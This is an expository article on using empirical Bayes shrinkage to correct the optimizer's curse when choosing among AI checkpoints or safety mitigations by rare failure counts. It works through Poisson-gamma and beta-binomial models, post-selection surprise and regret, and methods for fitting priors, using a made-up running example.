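# Empirical Bayes shrinkage of rare failure counts when choosing among AI checkpoints and mitigations

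## Why the candidate with the fewest failures tends to disappoint

Empirical Bayes shrinkage is a statistical method for estimating several similar rates together when there is little data on each. It uses the whole group to estimate how much the true rates differ, and uses that to decide how far to move each estimate toward the group's overall rate. The method suits AI developers who are comparing several versions of a model on a rare failure.

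The candidates may be checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training, or one model under different mitigations, which are safeguards such as an output filter or an extra round of training. The developer puts each candidate through a few hundred trials and scores each trial as a failure (the model leaks a password, say) or no failure. Most candidates fail a handful of times. The developer then has to choose one candidate and estimate its failure rate, which is the share of trials that would fail in the long run. The obvious procedure is to choose the candidate with the fewest failures and report the share of its trials that failed. On average, that share is lower than the candidate's true failure rate, even if every trial was fair and nobody made a mistake.

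### Small counts, and what zero failures leaves open

If a candidate fails each of n independent trials with the same probability p, the number of failures follows the binomial distribution. The chance of exactly k failures is C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to place k failures among n trials. When p is small and n is large, the Poisson distribution with mean λ = np gives almost the same chance, e^(−λ) λᵏ / k!. For example, with a failure rate of 0.6% and 500 trials, the mean is 3 failures, and the chance of seeing none is 4.93% under the binomial and 4.98% under the Poisson. The Poisson also works when exposure is measured in a quantity such as hours of use instead of a number of trials.

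The standard deviation of such a count is roughly the square root of its mean. For a mean of 3 failures, that is about 1.7, more than half the mean. A candidate with this failure rate shows at most one failure in about a fifth of tests.

In *PresenceBench* (2026), an exploratory evaluation of how language models adapt to a user's state, human raters found replies below the benchmark's safety floor in 6 of 72 cases with an added orchestration policy and in 1 of 72 without it. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.6 to +15.7 percentage points, which includes zero. Fisher's exact test, which computes how often chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven, gives p = 0.116, or 0.579 after adjustment for the other safety comparisons. *PresenceBench* therefore does not claim that the policy reduces safety.

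A count of zero needs separate treatment, because the observed rate of 0% is not a believable estimate. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Any higher failure rate would have produced no failures less than one time in twenty. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this 95% upper limit to surgeons reporting a series of more than 30 operations without complications. With 500 trials the limit is 0.6%, or about one failure in 167 uses.

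*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI safety tests and computes how much a result of zero failures should shift belief between two failure rates. With 520 prompts, the size of the public AdvBench suite, zero failures is only 1.3 times as likely at a rate of 0.05% as at 0.1%. Between 0.5% and 1%, it favours the lower rate by nearly 14 to 1. Applied to the case above, with 500 trials and rates of 0.3% and 0.6%, Kaur's formula gives a ratio of about 4.5 to 1 in favour of the lower rate after no failures and about 2.2 to 1 after one. The difference between one failure and none may well settle the choice between two candidates, but it changes the odds only by a factor of about two. These calculations assume roughly independent trials, and a suite full of near-duplicate prompts has fewer independent trials than its size suggests.

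### Eight candidates with the same failure rate

Suppose that eight candidates all have a true failure rate of 0.6% and that each gets 500 trials, so each has 3 failures on average. The developer doesn't know the rates are equal and picks the candidate with the fewest failures. The lowest count is 0 in 33% of such comparisons, 1 in 50%, 2 in 16%, and 3 or more in about 1%. It averages about 0.85, so the developer reports an average failure rate of 0.17% for a candidate that will go on to fail about three and a half times as often.

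Each of the eight observed rates is right on average on its own, but choosing the lowest one makes the estimate too low. These counts differ only by luck, so the candidate with the lowest count is the luckiest, and we shouldn't expect that luck to continue after the test. The error grows with the number of candidates. With three, the lowest count averages about 1.6 failures; with thirty, it averages about 0.2, and there is a 78% chance that at least one candidate shows no failures.

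The 3/n limit goes wrong in the same way. If the developer names a candidate before testing and its true rate is just above 0.6%, it will show no failures about 5% of the time, which makes the limit too low. With eight candidates at that rate, at least one shows no failures in nearly a third of comparisons, and the developer selects that candidate.

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) give the general reason in *Valuing Winners*, a study of randomized experiments with several treatments. The maximum of several numbers is a convex function of them, so when higher outcomes are better, as in their study, Jensen's inequality implies that the highest estimate is on average at least as high as the highest true mean. For failure rates, where lower is better, the inequality reverses. The lowest observed rate is on average no higher than the lowest true rate, and with noisy counts it is usually well below.

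People who choose among investments noticed this pattern long before anyone tested a language model. Harrison and March (1984) wrote of "postdecision surprises", the differences between what an option brings and what the decision maker expected. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the effect its current name and showed that the option with the best estimate disappoints on average even when every estimate is unbiased. In auctions, a similar effect is called the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is likely to be the one who most overrated the prize. *The Optimizer's Curse* cites a 1971 paper on competitive bidding by Capen, Clapp and Campbell and a 1974 note by Brown on bias in revenue estimates for capital projects.

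Smith and Winkler's standard example has three options, each with a true value of zero, and estimates with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. (The match with the 0.85 failures above is a coincidence.) With thirty options, the highest estimate averages about two standard deviations above the true value, according to a textbook passage quoted in the essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

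A reader of that essay objected that options rarely have exactly equal value, and that the curse matters less the more the true values vary. The second point is right, and Smith and Winkler (2007) show how fast the curse fades in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, which fixes an error in their original simulation. When the true values of the three options are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is still 0.54 standard deviations, not the 0.22 reported in the 2006 paper. It falls to 0.21 when they are two standard deviations apart and 0.07 when they are three apart. The chance of picking the best option at those three spacings is 73%, 92% and 98%.

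These figures assume normally distributed errors, so they are only approximate for small counts. In the example of 500 trials, the sampling error has a standard deviation of about 0.35 percentage points. True rates would have to differ by about 0.7 points, which is more than the average rate, for the winner's curse to be minor. Candidates that share most of their training may well have true rates closer together than that.

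### Surprise and regret

The candidate a developer picks may have a higher true failure rate than the one reported, and it may not be the best of the set.

Post-selection surprise measures the first error: it is the selected candidate's true failure rate minus the rate reported for it at the time of the choice. With failures, a positive surprise is bad news. (The literature on investments has the opposite sign, since there a high value is good.) Regret measures the second error: it is the selected candidate's true failure rate minus that of the truly best candidate. It can never be negative. A line of subtraction links the two:

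surprise = regret + (best true rate − reported rate)

Berman and colleagues derive this identity for experiments, under other names, and point out that regret depends only on which option the decision maker selects, not on its estimate.

In the example of eight equal candidates, regret is zero, so the whole surprise of 0.43 percentage points comes from the reported rate being too low. In a more realistic group, four candidates have a true rate of 0.4% and four have a rate of 0.8%, again with 500 trials each and ties broken at random. The lowest count averages 0.61 failures, so the reported rate averages 0.12%. The developer picks one of the four better candidates about 85% of the time, and the selected candidate's true rate averages 0.46%. The average surprise is therefore 0.34 points, of which 0.06 is regret and 0.28 is the gap between the best true rate and the reported rate.

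Correcting the reported rate from 0.12% to 0.46% would bring the average surprise to zero, but regret would stay at 0.06 points because the developer would still deploy the same candidate. This usually happens when all candidates have had the same number of trials, because pulling every estimate toward the group average by the same proportion keeps them in the same order.

Unequal testing changes this, as a puzzle from another reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* shows. Ten boxes of gold coins are each labeled with their contents plus some random error. One box has a precise label that reads 50. The other nine have very noisy labels, the highest of which reads 60, though all nine hold 45 coins. Whoever takes the box marked 60 gets 15 fewer coins than the label led them to expect. Five of those coins are regret at not taking the precise box, which held 50, and the other 10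 are the amount by which the label overstated even the best box. A correction that discounts noisy labels more heavily leads to choosing the precise box instead. A similar choice in safety testing would be between a new mitigation with no failures in 50 trials and an older one with three failures in 2,000.

### The running example, and what a prior is

The following made-up results serve as the common example for the methods below. Each candidate has had 500 trials.

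| Candidate | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Observed rate | 0% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Together, the candidates failed 24 times in 4,000 trials, a rate of 0.6%. A developer who chooses the candidate with the fewest failures picks A. What failure rate should the report give for A?

Treating the candidates as unrelated gives A an estimated failure rate of 0%, while treating them as identical and pooling all 4,000 trials gives every candidate an estimate of 0.6%. The table alone does not rule out identical candidates. Eight candidates that all had a rate of 0.6% would produce at least one count of zero in 33% of comparisons, and at least one count of seven or more in 24%. But checkpoints and mitigations do differ, and complete pooling would discard any information the counts contain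 about those differences. Partial pooling is a compromise that gives A an estimate somewhere between 0% and 0.6%.

The best estimate of A's failure rate depends on how much the true failure rates vary across candidates. If they hardly vary, A was mostly lucky and its estimate should be near 0.6%. If they vary widely, zero failures is good evidence that A is better. A prior describes this variation as a distribution of true failure rates across candidates, assumed before looking at any one candidate's count. Combining the prior with A's count gives the posterior mean, which is A's expected failure rate given both.

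To correct for the optimizer's curse, Smith and Winkler recommend ranking and reporting options by their posterior means. They attribute the curse to conditioning. For a given true rate, the observed rate is correct on average over many repetitions of the test. But the developer knows one count and not the true rate, so the relevant average is the mean of the possible true rates given that count, which is the posterior mean. If the prior is right, the posterior mean is still correct on average after the developer picks the candidate with the lowest one.

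One of the essay's readers objected to that "if" too, because they could not see what prior to use. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* shows that priors meant to contain no information give conflicting estimates when the count is zero. Adding an imaginary failure and an imaginary success to the record puts A's failure rate at about 0.2%, while adding half of each puts it at about 0.1%. The 3/n limit is not a safe substitute either. The same paper warns that cautious upper limits can backfire when used in further calculations. For example, a planner who treated A's limit of 0.6% as its expected rate would expect 6,000 failures in a million uses, even though A had no observed failures.

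Empirical Bayes estimates the prior from the failure counts of all eight candidates, including A, which indicate how much the true rates vary. This makes sense only if the candidates are exchangeable, meaning that nothing known before testing suggests one is likely to be better or worse than another. Eight checkpoints from similar training runs might be exchangeable. If A were the only candidate with an output filter, the developer would have reason to expect fewer failures from it before any testing, and the other seven would be a poor guide to its rate.

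## How pooled models turn failure counts into estimates

If the eight candidates are exchangeable, one prior can describe all of them and be combined with each candidate's count. Statisticians mostly use two models for this. The Poisson-gamma model treats the failure count as Poisson and uses a gamma prior. The beta-binomial model treats it as binomial and uses a beta prior. In both models, the prior has the same algebraic form as the probability of the count, so applying Bayes' rule only requires adding a few numbers.

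### The Poisson-gamma model

A gamma distribution covers the positive numbers and has two parameters, a and b. Its density at a failure rate p is proportional to

pᵃ⁻¹ e^(−bp)

The prior has mean a/b and standard deviation (√a)/b. The running example uses a = 4.2 and b = 700, which reproduce the average and spread of the eight counts. These values give the prior a mean of 0.6% and a standard deviation of 0.29 percentage points, with 95% of true failure rates between about 0.17% and 1.30%.

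A candidate with failure rate p has y failures in n trials with probability e^(−np) (np)ʸ / y!. Only the factors that contain p matter for comparing one possible rate with another, and those are pʸ e^(−np). Bayes' rule multiplies them by the prior:

pᵃ⁻¹ e^(−bp) × pʸ e^(−np) = pᵃ⁺ʸ⁻¹ e^(−(b+n)p)

This is a gamma density again, with a + y in place of a and b + n in place of b. Its mean, the posterior mean, is therefore

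(a + y) / (b + n)

Updating the prior adds the candidate's failures to a and its trials to b. The prior has the same weight as an earlier test with 4.2 failures in 700 trials, so b is the prior strength. Candidate A had no failures in 500 trials, so its posterior mean is (4.2 + 0)/(700 + 500), or 0.35%.

| Candidate | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in 500 trials | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
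| Observed rate | 0% | 0.20% | 0.40% | 0.40% | 0.60% | 0.80% | 1.00% | 1.40% |
| Posterior mean | 0.35% | 0.43% | 0.52% | 0.52% | 0.60% | 0.68% | 0.77% | 0.93% |

Bayes' rule gives a distribution for each candidate's failure rate, as well as a posterior mean. For A, 95% of that distribution lies between about 0.10% and 0.76%. Under the model, the expected number of failures in another 500 trials of A is 1.75, and the chance of again seeing none is 23%.

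The same formula can be written as a weighted average of the candidate's observed rate and the group's rate:

(a + y) / (b + n) = w × (y/n) + (1 − w) × (a/b), where w = n / (b + n)

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives y/(b + n) plus a/(b + n), which is the left-hand side. With 500 trials and a prior strength of 700, the weight w on each candidate's own data is 500/1,200, or 0.42, and the group's rate gets the remaining 0.58. H's observed rate is 0.8 percentage points above the group's rate, so its posterior mean is 0.33 points above. The weight w depends on the number of trials and not on how many failed. It would be 0.07 after 50 trials and 0.88 after 5,000.

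The weight of 0.42 is also the share of the variance in counts that comes from true differences between candidates. If all eight candidates had a true rate of 0.6%, their counts would have a variance of 3, equal to the mean. Under the prior, true rates also differ, which adds 2.14 of extra variance, called overdispersion. The total is 5.14, and 2.14/5.14 is 0.42. So the model keeps 42% of each candidate's deviation from the mean as a true difference and discards the rest as chance.

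The textbook chapter *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression* derives the same rule for measurements with normal errors. Its estimate is M + B(x − M), where x is the measurement, M is the group mean, and B is the variance of the true values divided by the total variance.

### The beta-binomial model

The beta distribution covers only the numbers between 0 and 1, which suits a failure rate better. Its density is proportional to pᵅ⁻¹ (1 − p)ᵝ⁻¹, and its mean is α/(α + β). The factors of the binomial probability that contain p are pʸ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʸ. Multiplying the two gives

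pᵅ⁺ʸ⁻¹ (1 − p)ᵝ⁺ⁿ⁻ʸ⁻¹

This is another beta density, with α + y in place of α and β + n − y in place of β. The posterior mean is

(α + y) / (α + β + n)

α acts like a number of earlier failures, β like a number of earlier trials without failure, and α + β is the prior strength. The weighted average has the same form as before, with w = n/(α + β + n). Adding one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to A's record is the same as using a beta prior with α = β = 1. That prior has a mean of 50% and the weight of two trials, so it moves the estimate slightly toward an implausible rate.

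We can match the gamma prior by setting α = 4.2 and β = 695.8. The prior strength is again 700, and the two formulas give exactly the same posterior means. If we match the gamma prior's standard deviation instead of its strength, we get α ≈ 4.17 and β ≈ 690.6, which changes A's estimate from 0.350% to 0.349% and H's from 0.933% to 0.935%.

The beta-binomial and Poisson-gamma models agree because failures are rare. When p is small, the binomial factor (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʸ is close to the Poisson factor e^(−np). A binomial count has variance np(1 − p), and a Poisson count has variance np. At a failure rate of 0.6%, the binomial variance is only 0.6% smaller, which is negligible, but at a rate of 30% it is 30% smaller. A developer whose checkpoints fail that often is better off with the beta-binomial. The Poisson-gamma model is the natural choice when one session can contain several failures.

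Both derivations assume that the candidates' test errors are independent of each other, which is doubtful if every candidate faced the same 500 prompts. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reprints an example from Smith and Winkler that shows how this affects selection. Two options have equal true values, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and whoever picks the higher estimate overrates the choice on average. If the errors always coincide, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the bias disappears. Shared prompts therefore reduce the error that comes from selection. But if those prompts are unusually easy, all eight candidates look better than they are and the group's failure rate is also too low, which pooling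 cannot correct.

### Why a posterior mean survives selection

Ben-Haim's proof of the optimizer's curse assumes that a candidate's observed failure rate equals its true rate on average. Posterior means do not have that property. A candidate with a true rate of 0.2% averages one failure in 500 trials, but its posterior mean averages 0.43%. By design, shrinkage overestimates the failure rates of good candidates, which offsets the lucky low counts that help candidates get selected.

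Under the right prior, the offset is exact. Write s for the selected candidate, pₛ for its true rate and mₛ for its posterior mean. Once the counts are in, the selection rule has settled which candidate s is, and the posterior mean is by definition the average of the possible true rates given those counts. Therefore

E[pₛ − mₛ | counts] = 0

where E[ · | counts] stands for that average. This holds for every possible set of counts, so it also holds on average over all of them. The average post-selection surprise is zero. Smith and Winkler based their remedy on this result, and *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) works through the algebra. The proof never uses the fact that the developer picked the lowest estimate. García Rasines, in *Selective Inference*, a set of lecture notes, states the result for any selection criterion.

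However, the choice must depend only on the data used to compute the posterior mean, apart from random tie-breaking. If a developer also considers helpfulness, and more helpful models tend to leak more passwords, a posterior mean based only on failure counts will be wrong for the candidate that wins on both measures.

In the running example, suppose that the true rates of eight candidates come from the gamma prior with a = 4.2 and b = 700, and that each candidate gets 500 trials. If a developer selects the candidate with the fewest failures, its count averages 0.49, which gives an average observed rate of 0.10%. Its true rate averages 0.39%, and so does its posterior mean. In 58% of such comparisons, at least one candidate has no failures. The candidate selected in those cases has an average true rate of 0.35%, which equals the posterior mean for a count of zero.

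A candidate that the developer named before testing, and that then had no failures, would also have an average true rate of 0.35%. Testing more candidates doesn't make a clean result count for less, as Dawid (1994) pointed out in *Selection Paradoxes of Bayesian Inference*. A posterior distribution already takes all the data into account, so it is the same whether the developer picked the candidate in advance or after seeing the results. Many people find this hard to accept, because a clean result is much easier to find among thirty candidates than among eight.

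Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, illustrates the point with a simulation of drug screening. In each run he generated ten true treatment effects with a variance of 1 and added measurement errors with a variance of 4. He kept one treatment at random from each of 500 runs, and the treatment with the highest measurement from each of another 500. The selected treatments had higher measurements, but a given measurement predicted about the same true effect in both groups. When he regressed true effects on measured ones, the slope was 0.19 for the random treatments and 0.20 for the selected ones, close to the theoretical weight of 0.2 for both.

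According to Senn, anyone who can write down the prior already knows the whole population of treatments, so the other nine results, a small sample from that population, add nothing. That is a lot to claim to know, and Dawid himself concluded that people should think harder about convenient priors of this kind, which he said usually have an "unreasonable determinism property".

In a second simulation, Senn assumed that the ten treatments belong to a chemical class whose average is unknown. The slopes for random and selected treatments then differed, because the other nine measurements provide information about the class. A posterior mean that uses all ten measurements still needs no adjustment for selection, but one that uses only the highest measurement does. Senn (2013), in *Dawid’s Selection Paradox*, describes this kind of model as a way to partly restore the intuition that selection should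 matter. Empirical Bayes also estimates the group's average from the candidates, so the other seven counts affect A's estimate, but only through a and b.

Efron (2011), in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias*, approaches the problem from the other end. He starts with a large number of estimates, of which the few largest probably overstate the truth, and corrects them with a formula that Robbins first reported in 1956. Robbins's version for Poisson counts is short. If P(y) is the share of all candidates that have y failures, a candidate with y failures has an expected count in a repeat of the same test of

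(y + 1) × P(y + 1) / P(y)

The formula holds because multiplying the Poisson probability of y failures by the mean gives y + 1 times the probability of y + 1 failures. It contains no prior, since the shares P(y) already reflect how true rates vary. Under the gamma prior of the running example, P(0) is 0.104 and P(1) is 0.182. A candidate with no failures is therefore expected to have 1.75 failures in its next 500 trials, which is 0.35% again.

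Applying the formula directly to the eight observed counts gives nonsensical estimates. Only A had no failures and only B had exactly one, so A's expected count is 1. Two candidates had two failures, so B's expected count is 2 × 2/1, or 4. No candidate had six failures, so G, with five, gets an expected count of zero. The formula needs either a very large number of candidates or a smooth curve for P(y), which the gamma prior supplies.

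### What the guarantee averages over

A developer has eight particular checkpoints with fixed true failure rates. Frequentists want a procedure that works when someone repeats the test on those same eight checkpoints, not only on average over a prior, and posterior means don't guarantee that. The table below applies the same prior (a = 4.2, b = 700) to three fixed sets of candidates with 500 trials each.

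| True rates of the eight candidates | Average true rate of the selected candidate | Average surprise when reporting the observed rate | Average surprise when reporting the posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.6% | 0.60% | +0.43 points | +0.18 points |
| Four at 0.4%, four at 0.8% | 0.46% | +0.34 points | +0.06 points |
| All 0.2% | 0.20% | +0.19 points | −0.15 points |

In all three sets, the average surprise is closer to zero with the posterior mean, but never exactly zero. The guarantee is only that positive and negative surprises cancel when averaged over all the sets the prior could produce, weighted by each set's probability. A developer with one set of checkpoints can't use it to tell whether the error in that set is positive or negative.

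Intervals have the same weakness. García Rasines draws true values from a normal distribution, adds measurement error and keeps only the cases with a positive measurement. The 90% intervals still contain the true value 90% of the time on average over the prior, but this rate varies much more from one true value to another than it would without the selection.

One reply to this objection needs no prior. James and Stein proved in 1961 that, for four or more independent measurements with normal errors of equal variance, shrinking toward the group mean gives a lower expected total squared error than using the raw measurements, whatever the true values are. The theorem does not strictly apply to small failure counts. It also concerns the group's total error, whereas a developer who deploys one candidate cares about that candidate's error. Efron makes the same distinction in a later article. *James–Stein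 Estimation and Ridge Regression* reports a simulation based on the batting averages of 18 baseball players. Shrinkage cut the total squared error from 0.0384 to 0.0235, but it made the estimates worse for the two players with the highest true averages and the two with the lowest. Picking the candidate with the lowest failure rate tends to select from one of those extremes.

The right kind of average depends partly on how the selection took place. García Rasines explains Yekutieli's distinction with the example of a university that admits students above a certain grade. If each student has their own ability, every new applicant brings a new true value along with a new grade, and the ordinary posterior is correct for those admitted. If the university wants to estimate the average ability of the whole school from the admitted students' grades, all the grades depend on a single fixed value,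 and the analysis has to allow for the missing low grades.

Choosing among eight separately trained checkpoints, each tested once, resembles the case of individual abilities. But a developer may instead test one checkpoint repeatedly until a run of 500 trials comes out clean, and report only that run. Any checkpoint with a failure rate below 100% will eventually produce a clean run, so the clean run on its own gives no information about the rate. The corrected posterior in García Rasines's notes divides by the probability that a result passes the selection. Here that gives back the prior, with a mean of 0.6%, whereas the ordinary formula would give 0.35%. Selection leaves a posterior mean unaffected only if the mean is calculated from all the runs, including the discarded ones.

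Everything above also depends on the prior being right. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) describes Bayesian analysis as arguably especially sensitive to the choice of prior when there is selection. A very weak prior doesn't solve this problem, because as b falls toward zero, with a/b held at 0.6%, the weight on the candidate's own data rises toward 1 and A's posterior mean falls back toward 0%. A developer who chose such a prior to be neutral would in effect be assuming that true failure rates vary enormously, and would get almost no protection from the optimizer's curse.

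### When shrinkage changes the choice

With equal numbers of trials and a common prior, the posterior mean (a + y)/(b + n) has the same denominator for every candidate, so the ranking cannot change. C and D, with two failures each, stay tied. This is true of any common prior, not just a gamma. Each extra failure multiplies the posterior density by another factor of p, which moves probability toward higher rates and can't lower the mean. (The raw version of Robbins's formula does scramble the order, ranking B behind C, but only because it estimates the shares P(y) from eight candidates.)

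Shrinkage can change the ranking when candidates have had different numbers of trials, because each candidate's observed rate then gets a different weight. If one candidate has no failures in 50 trials and another has one in 1,000, the first has the lower observed rate, at 0% against 0.1%. But under the prior of the running example, its posterior mean is higher, at 4.2/750, or 0.56%, against 5.2/1,700, or 0.31%. Fifty clean trials hardly change the estimate for an untested candidate, since even a candidate with a failure rate of 0.6% has about a three in four chance of completing 50 trials without a failure. The less-tested candidate would need 674 clean trials in total to have the lower posterior mean. Similarly, a new mitigation with no failures in 50 trials has a posterior mean of 0.56%, while an older one with three failures in 2,000 has a posterior mean of 0.27%, so the older mitigation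 is the better choice.

When some candidates are tested more than others, the correction can therefore improve the choice of candidate as well as the reported failure rate. If the prior is right, choosing the candidate with the lowest posterior mean gives the lowest expected true failure rate of any rule that uses the same counts, and so the lowest expected regret.

Suppose a developer repeatedly chooses between one candidate with 50 trials and another with 1,000, with both true failure rates drawn from the gamma prior. Picking at random would give an average true failure rate of 0.60%. Picking the lower observed rate gives 0.57%, which is barely better, because the less-tested candidate usually has no failures and is therefore chosen. Picking the lower posterior mean gives 0.51%.

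Shrinkage also helps a candidate that looks bad after few trials. One failure in 50 trials is an observed rate of 2%, but the posterior mean is only 0.69%. Nine failures in 1,000 trials is an observed rate of 0.9%, and the posterior mean is 0.78%. The rule ranks the candidate with the higher observed rate first, because one failure in 50 trials may easily be bad luck, while nine in 1,000 probably are not. A candidate with no trials has an estimate of 0.6%, so it also ranks ahead of the one with nine failures.

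Choosing by posterior mean makes sense if harm grows in proportion to the number of failures, since the mean measures how many to expect. A developer who worries more about deploying an unusually bad candidate should also look at the posterior standard deviation, which is 0.30 percentage points for the candidate with 50 trials and 0.21 for the one with 1,000. If there is time, the developer can give the less-tested candidate more trials before choosing.

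## Choosing the prior from the candidates themselves

The prior with a = 4.2 and b = 700 came from the eight failure counts of the running example. Unless someone has tested similar candidates before, a developer has no other source for a prior, and eight small counts provide little evidence for choosing one.

### Fitting by moments

The simplest method, called the method of moments, picks the prior that reproduces the mean and variance of the counts. In the Poisson-gamma model, a candidate with n trials has an expected count of m = na/b. Chance alone gives the count a variance of m. Differences in true failure rates add n²a/b², which equals m²/a, so

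variance = m + m²/a

The eight counts have a mean of 3. Their squared deviations from the mean add up to 36, so the sample variance is 36/(8 − 1) = 5.14. Solving 5.14 = 3 + 9/a gives a = 9/(5.14 − 3) = 4.2. The prior strength is then b = 500 × 4.2/3 = 700.

The weight on each candidate's own data is again 0.42, or 1 − 3/5.14.

### How weak the evidence is

The fit depends entirely on the variance exceeding the mean by 2.14, and chance could produce an excess that large. The dispersion statistic, which is the sum of squared deviations divided by the mean, is 36/3 = 12. If all eight candidates had the same failure rate, this statistic would roughly follow a chi-squared distribution with 7 degrees of freedom, which has a mean of 7 and exceeds 12 about 10% of the time. The counts are therefore compatible with identical failure rates, in which case the right estimate for A is 0.6%, not 0.35%.

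They are also compatible with much larger differences. A rough 95% interval for the weight, based on the same chi-squared distribution, runs from 0 to 0.86, which puts A's estimate between 0.60% and 0.08%. A single failure can also change the fit substantially. If H had failed 6 times instead of 7, the prior strength would be 1,150 and A's estimate 0.40%; with 8 failures, they would be about 475 and 0.30%.

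Adding candidates narrows the interval for the weight slowly. With twenty candidates and the same ratio of variance to mean, it still runs from 0 to 0.73. Adding trials narrows it faster, because true differences between candidates add to the variance of the counts in proportion to the square of n, the number of trials per candidate. Eight candidates with the same spread of true rates and 5,000 trials each would give an interval of about 0.72 to 0.97. However, the correction matters less with that many trials because the observed rates are already fairly accurate.

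Suppose the counts had been 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4. The mean is again 3, but the variance is only 0.57, so the equation for a has no positive solution. The usual convention is to set the extra variance to zero, which pools the candidates completely and estimates 0.6% for all eight, regardless of any reason to expect them to differ. With eight candidates, the variance falls below the mean in roughly a quarter of comparisons, even when true rates vary as much as the prior in the running example implies.

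Even eight identical candidates with independent trials would produce counts with a variance this low only about 1% of the time. If every candidate faced the same prompts, and the same few prompts caused most of the failures, the counts would vary less than a Poisson model predicts. The low variance would then be partly due to the test suite, so a developer should compare failures prompt by prompt before concluding that the candidates are equal.

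When no candidate fails, the mean is zero and developers cannot fit a prior to the candidates' results. Developers who test for rare failures will often face this and will need a prior from another source.

### Marginal maximum likelihood

Another way to fit the prior, called marginal maximum likelihood, is to find the a and b that make the observed counts most probable after averaging over the true failure rates. This method uses every feature of the counts, not only their variance, and handles unequal numbers of trials without modification.

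For the running example, it gives a ≈ 5 and a prior strength of about 830, which raises A's estimate slightly, to 0.37%. The counts are only weak evidence for this prior, since they are about 1.5 times as probable under the best gamma prior as under a single common rate.

With few candidates, the maximum often lies at the edge of the possible range, where the prior strength is infinite and the fit pools completely. In *Rgbp*, which describes a software package for these models, Tak, Kelly and Morris (2016) warn that small samples can produce such boundary estimates. The method never works with one candidate, because a single binomial count has no finite best-fitting beta prior, as Nguyen, Pal and Dang (2026) prove in *A Revisit to Point Estimation Through the Empirical Bayes Method*. If some but not all trials fail, the likelihood keeps rising as the prior narrows around the observed rate,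 so the estimate equals the observed rate. The method of moments also fails with a single count, because it gives a negative parameter.

### A full hierarchical model

A full hierarchical model puts a second prior on the hyperparameters a and b and averages the results over all values that are plausible given the counts, instead of using a single prior. Complete pooling corresponds to an infinite prior strength, which is only one end of the range, so the model never has to pool completely.

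The second prior then matters a good deal. Tak and colleagues make the reciprocal of the prior strength, 1/b in their Poisson model, uniform over all positive values. They extend this choice from the normal model, where intervals based on it are known to contain the true values about as often as they should. In the running example, averaging over b in this way, with the group's rate held at 0.6%, gives A an estimate of 0.26%. The average weight on each candidate's own data is 0.57, compared with 0.42 from the moment fit. This seemingly neutral prior therefore shrinks the estimates less than the moment fit does, and gives the lucky candidate a lower estimated failure rate.

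For the very regular counts above, the same calculation gives a weight of 0.26 instead of zero. A candidate with 2 failures gets an estimate of 0.55%, slightly below the group's 0.6%.

This approach still needs some failures. With Tak and colleagues' second prior, the Poisson version requires at least two candidates with nonzero counts, and the user has to supply the group's rate. The beta-binomial version estimates that rate but requires at least two candidates whose count is neither zero nor the full number of trials. They recommend the beta-binomial version over the Poisson version for binomial data, such as results from test trials. If seven candidates have no failures and one has three, neither version gives a valid posterior distribution, and the developer has to add outside information.

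### A strength set by hand, or taken from earlier models

A developer can also estimate the group's rate from the counts and set the prior strength by judgment. *DIAG* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) does this when training language models on mathematics. It estimates how often problems on each topic yield a useful training example, meaning one that the model solves on some attempts and fails on others. The prior mean is the rate across all topics, and the prior strength is a constant chosen in advance. This keeps topics with few attempts from causing large swings in how new problems are allocated. But the method estimates each topic's yield, so its success in training is little evidence of how well it would estimate rare failure rates.

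A number such as 700 is hard to judge directly. It is easier to think about how much true failure rates vary relative to their mean. Under a gamma prior, the standard deviation divided by the mean is 1/√a. Calling this ratio c, the prior strength is

b = 1 / (c² × mean failure rate)

With a mean of 0.6%, a developer who expects a standard deviation of a quarter of the mean gets a strength of about 2,700 and an estimate of 0.51% for A. A standard deviation of half the mean gives about 670 and 0.34%, and one equal to the mean gives about 170 and 0.15%. Reasonable people could defend any of these choices. Fixing the strength removes the noise in the fit, but A's estimate then depends heavily on one person's opinion about c.

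Data from earlier model generations can better support that opinion. Suppose a developer has records from five past comparisons, each with eight candidates and 500 trials per candidate. The average failure rate may have changed between generations, but the developer can still pool the spread within each one. This gives 35 degrees of freedom instead of 7. With the same ratio of variance to mean as in the running example, the rough interval for the weight narrows to between 0.11 and 0.66, and A's estimate ranges from 0.53% to 0.21%.

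This works only if the new candidates vary about as much as the old ones did. Checkpoints from one training run may differ far less than mitigations that work in different ways, and a prior learned from the checkpoints would then shrink the estimates for the mitigations too much. Nguyen and colleagues describe a 1982 paper by Gutmann that tried to determine when an estimate should draw on past experiments rather than only the current one. Researchers have also tested priors from pilot data on language models.

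### Methods without a gamma or beta shape

Robbins's formula uses the share of candidates at each count instead of a prior, and it broke down on the eight counts. Jana, Polyanskiy and Wu (2024) explain in *Optimal empirical Bayes estimation for the Poisson model via minimum-distance methods* why this also happens in larger groups. If few candidates have a given count and more have the next one up, the formula gives a huge estimate. If no candidate has the next count, it gives zero. No candidate is ever above the highest count in a group, so H, which had the most failures, would get an estimated failure rate of zero.

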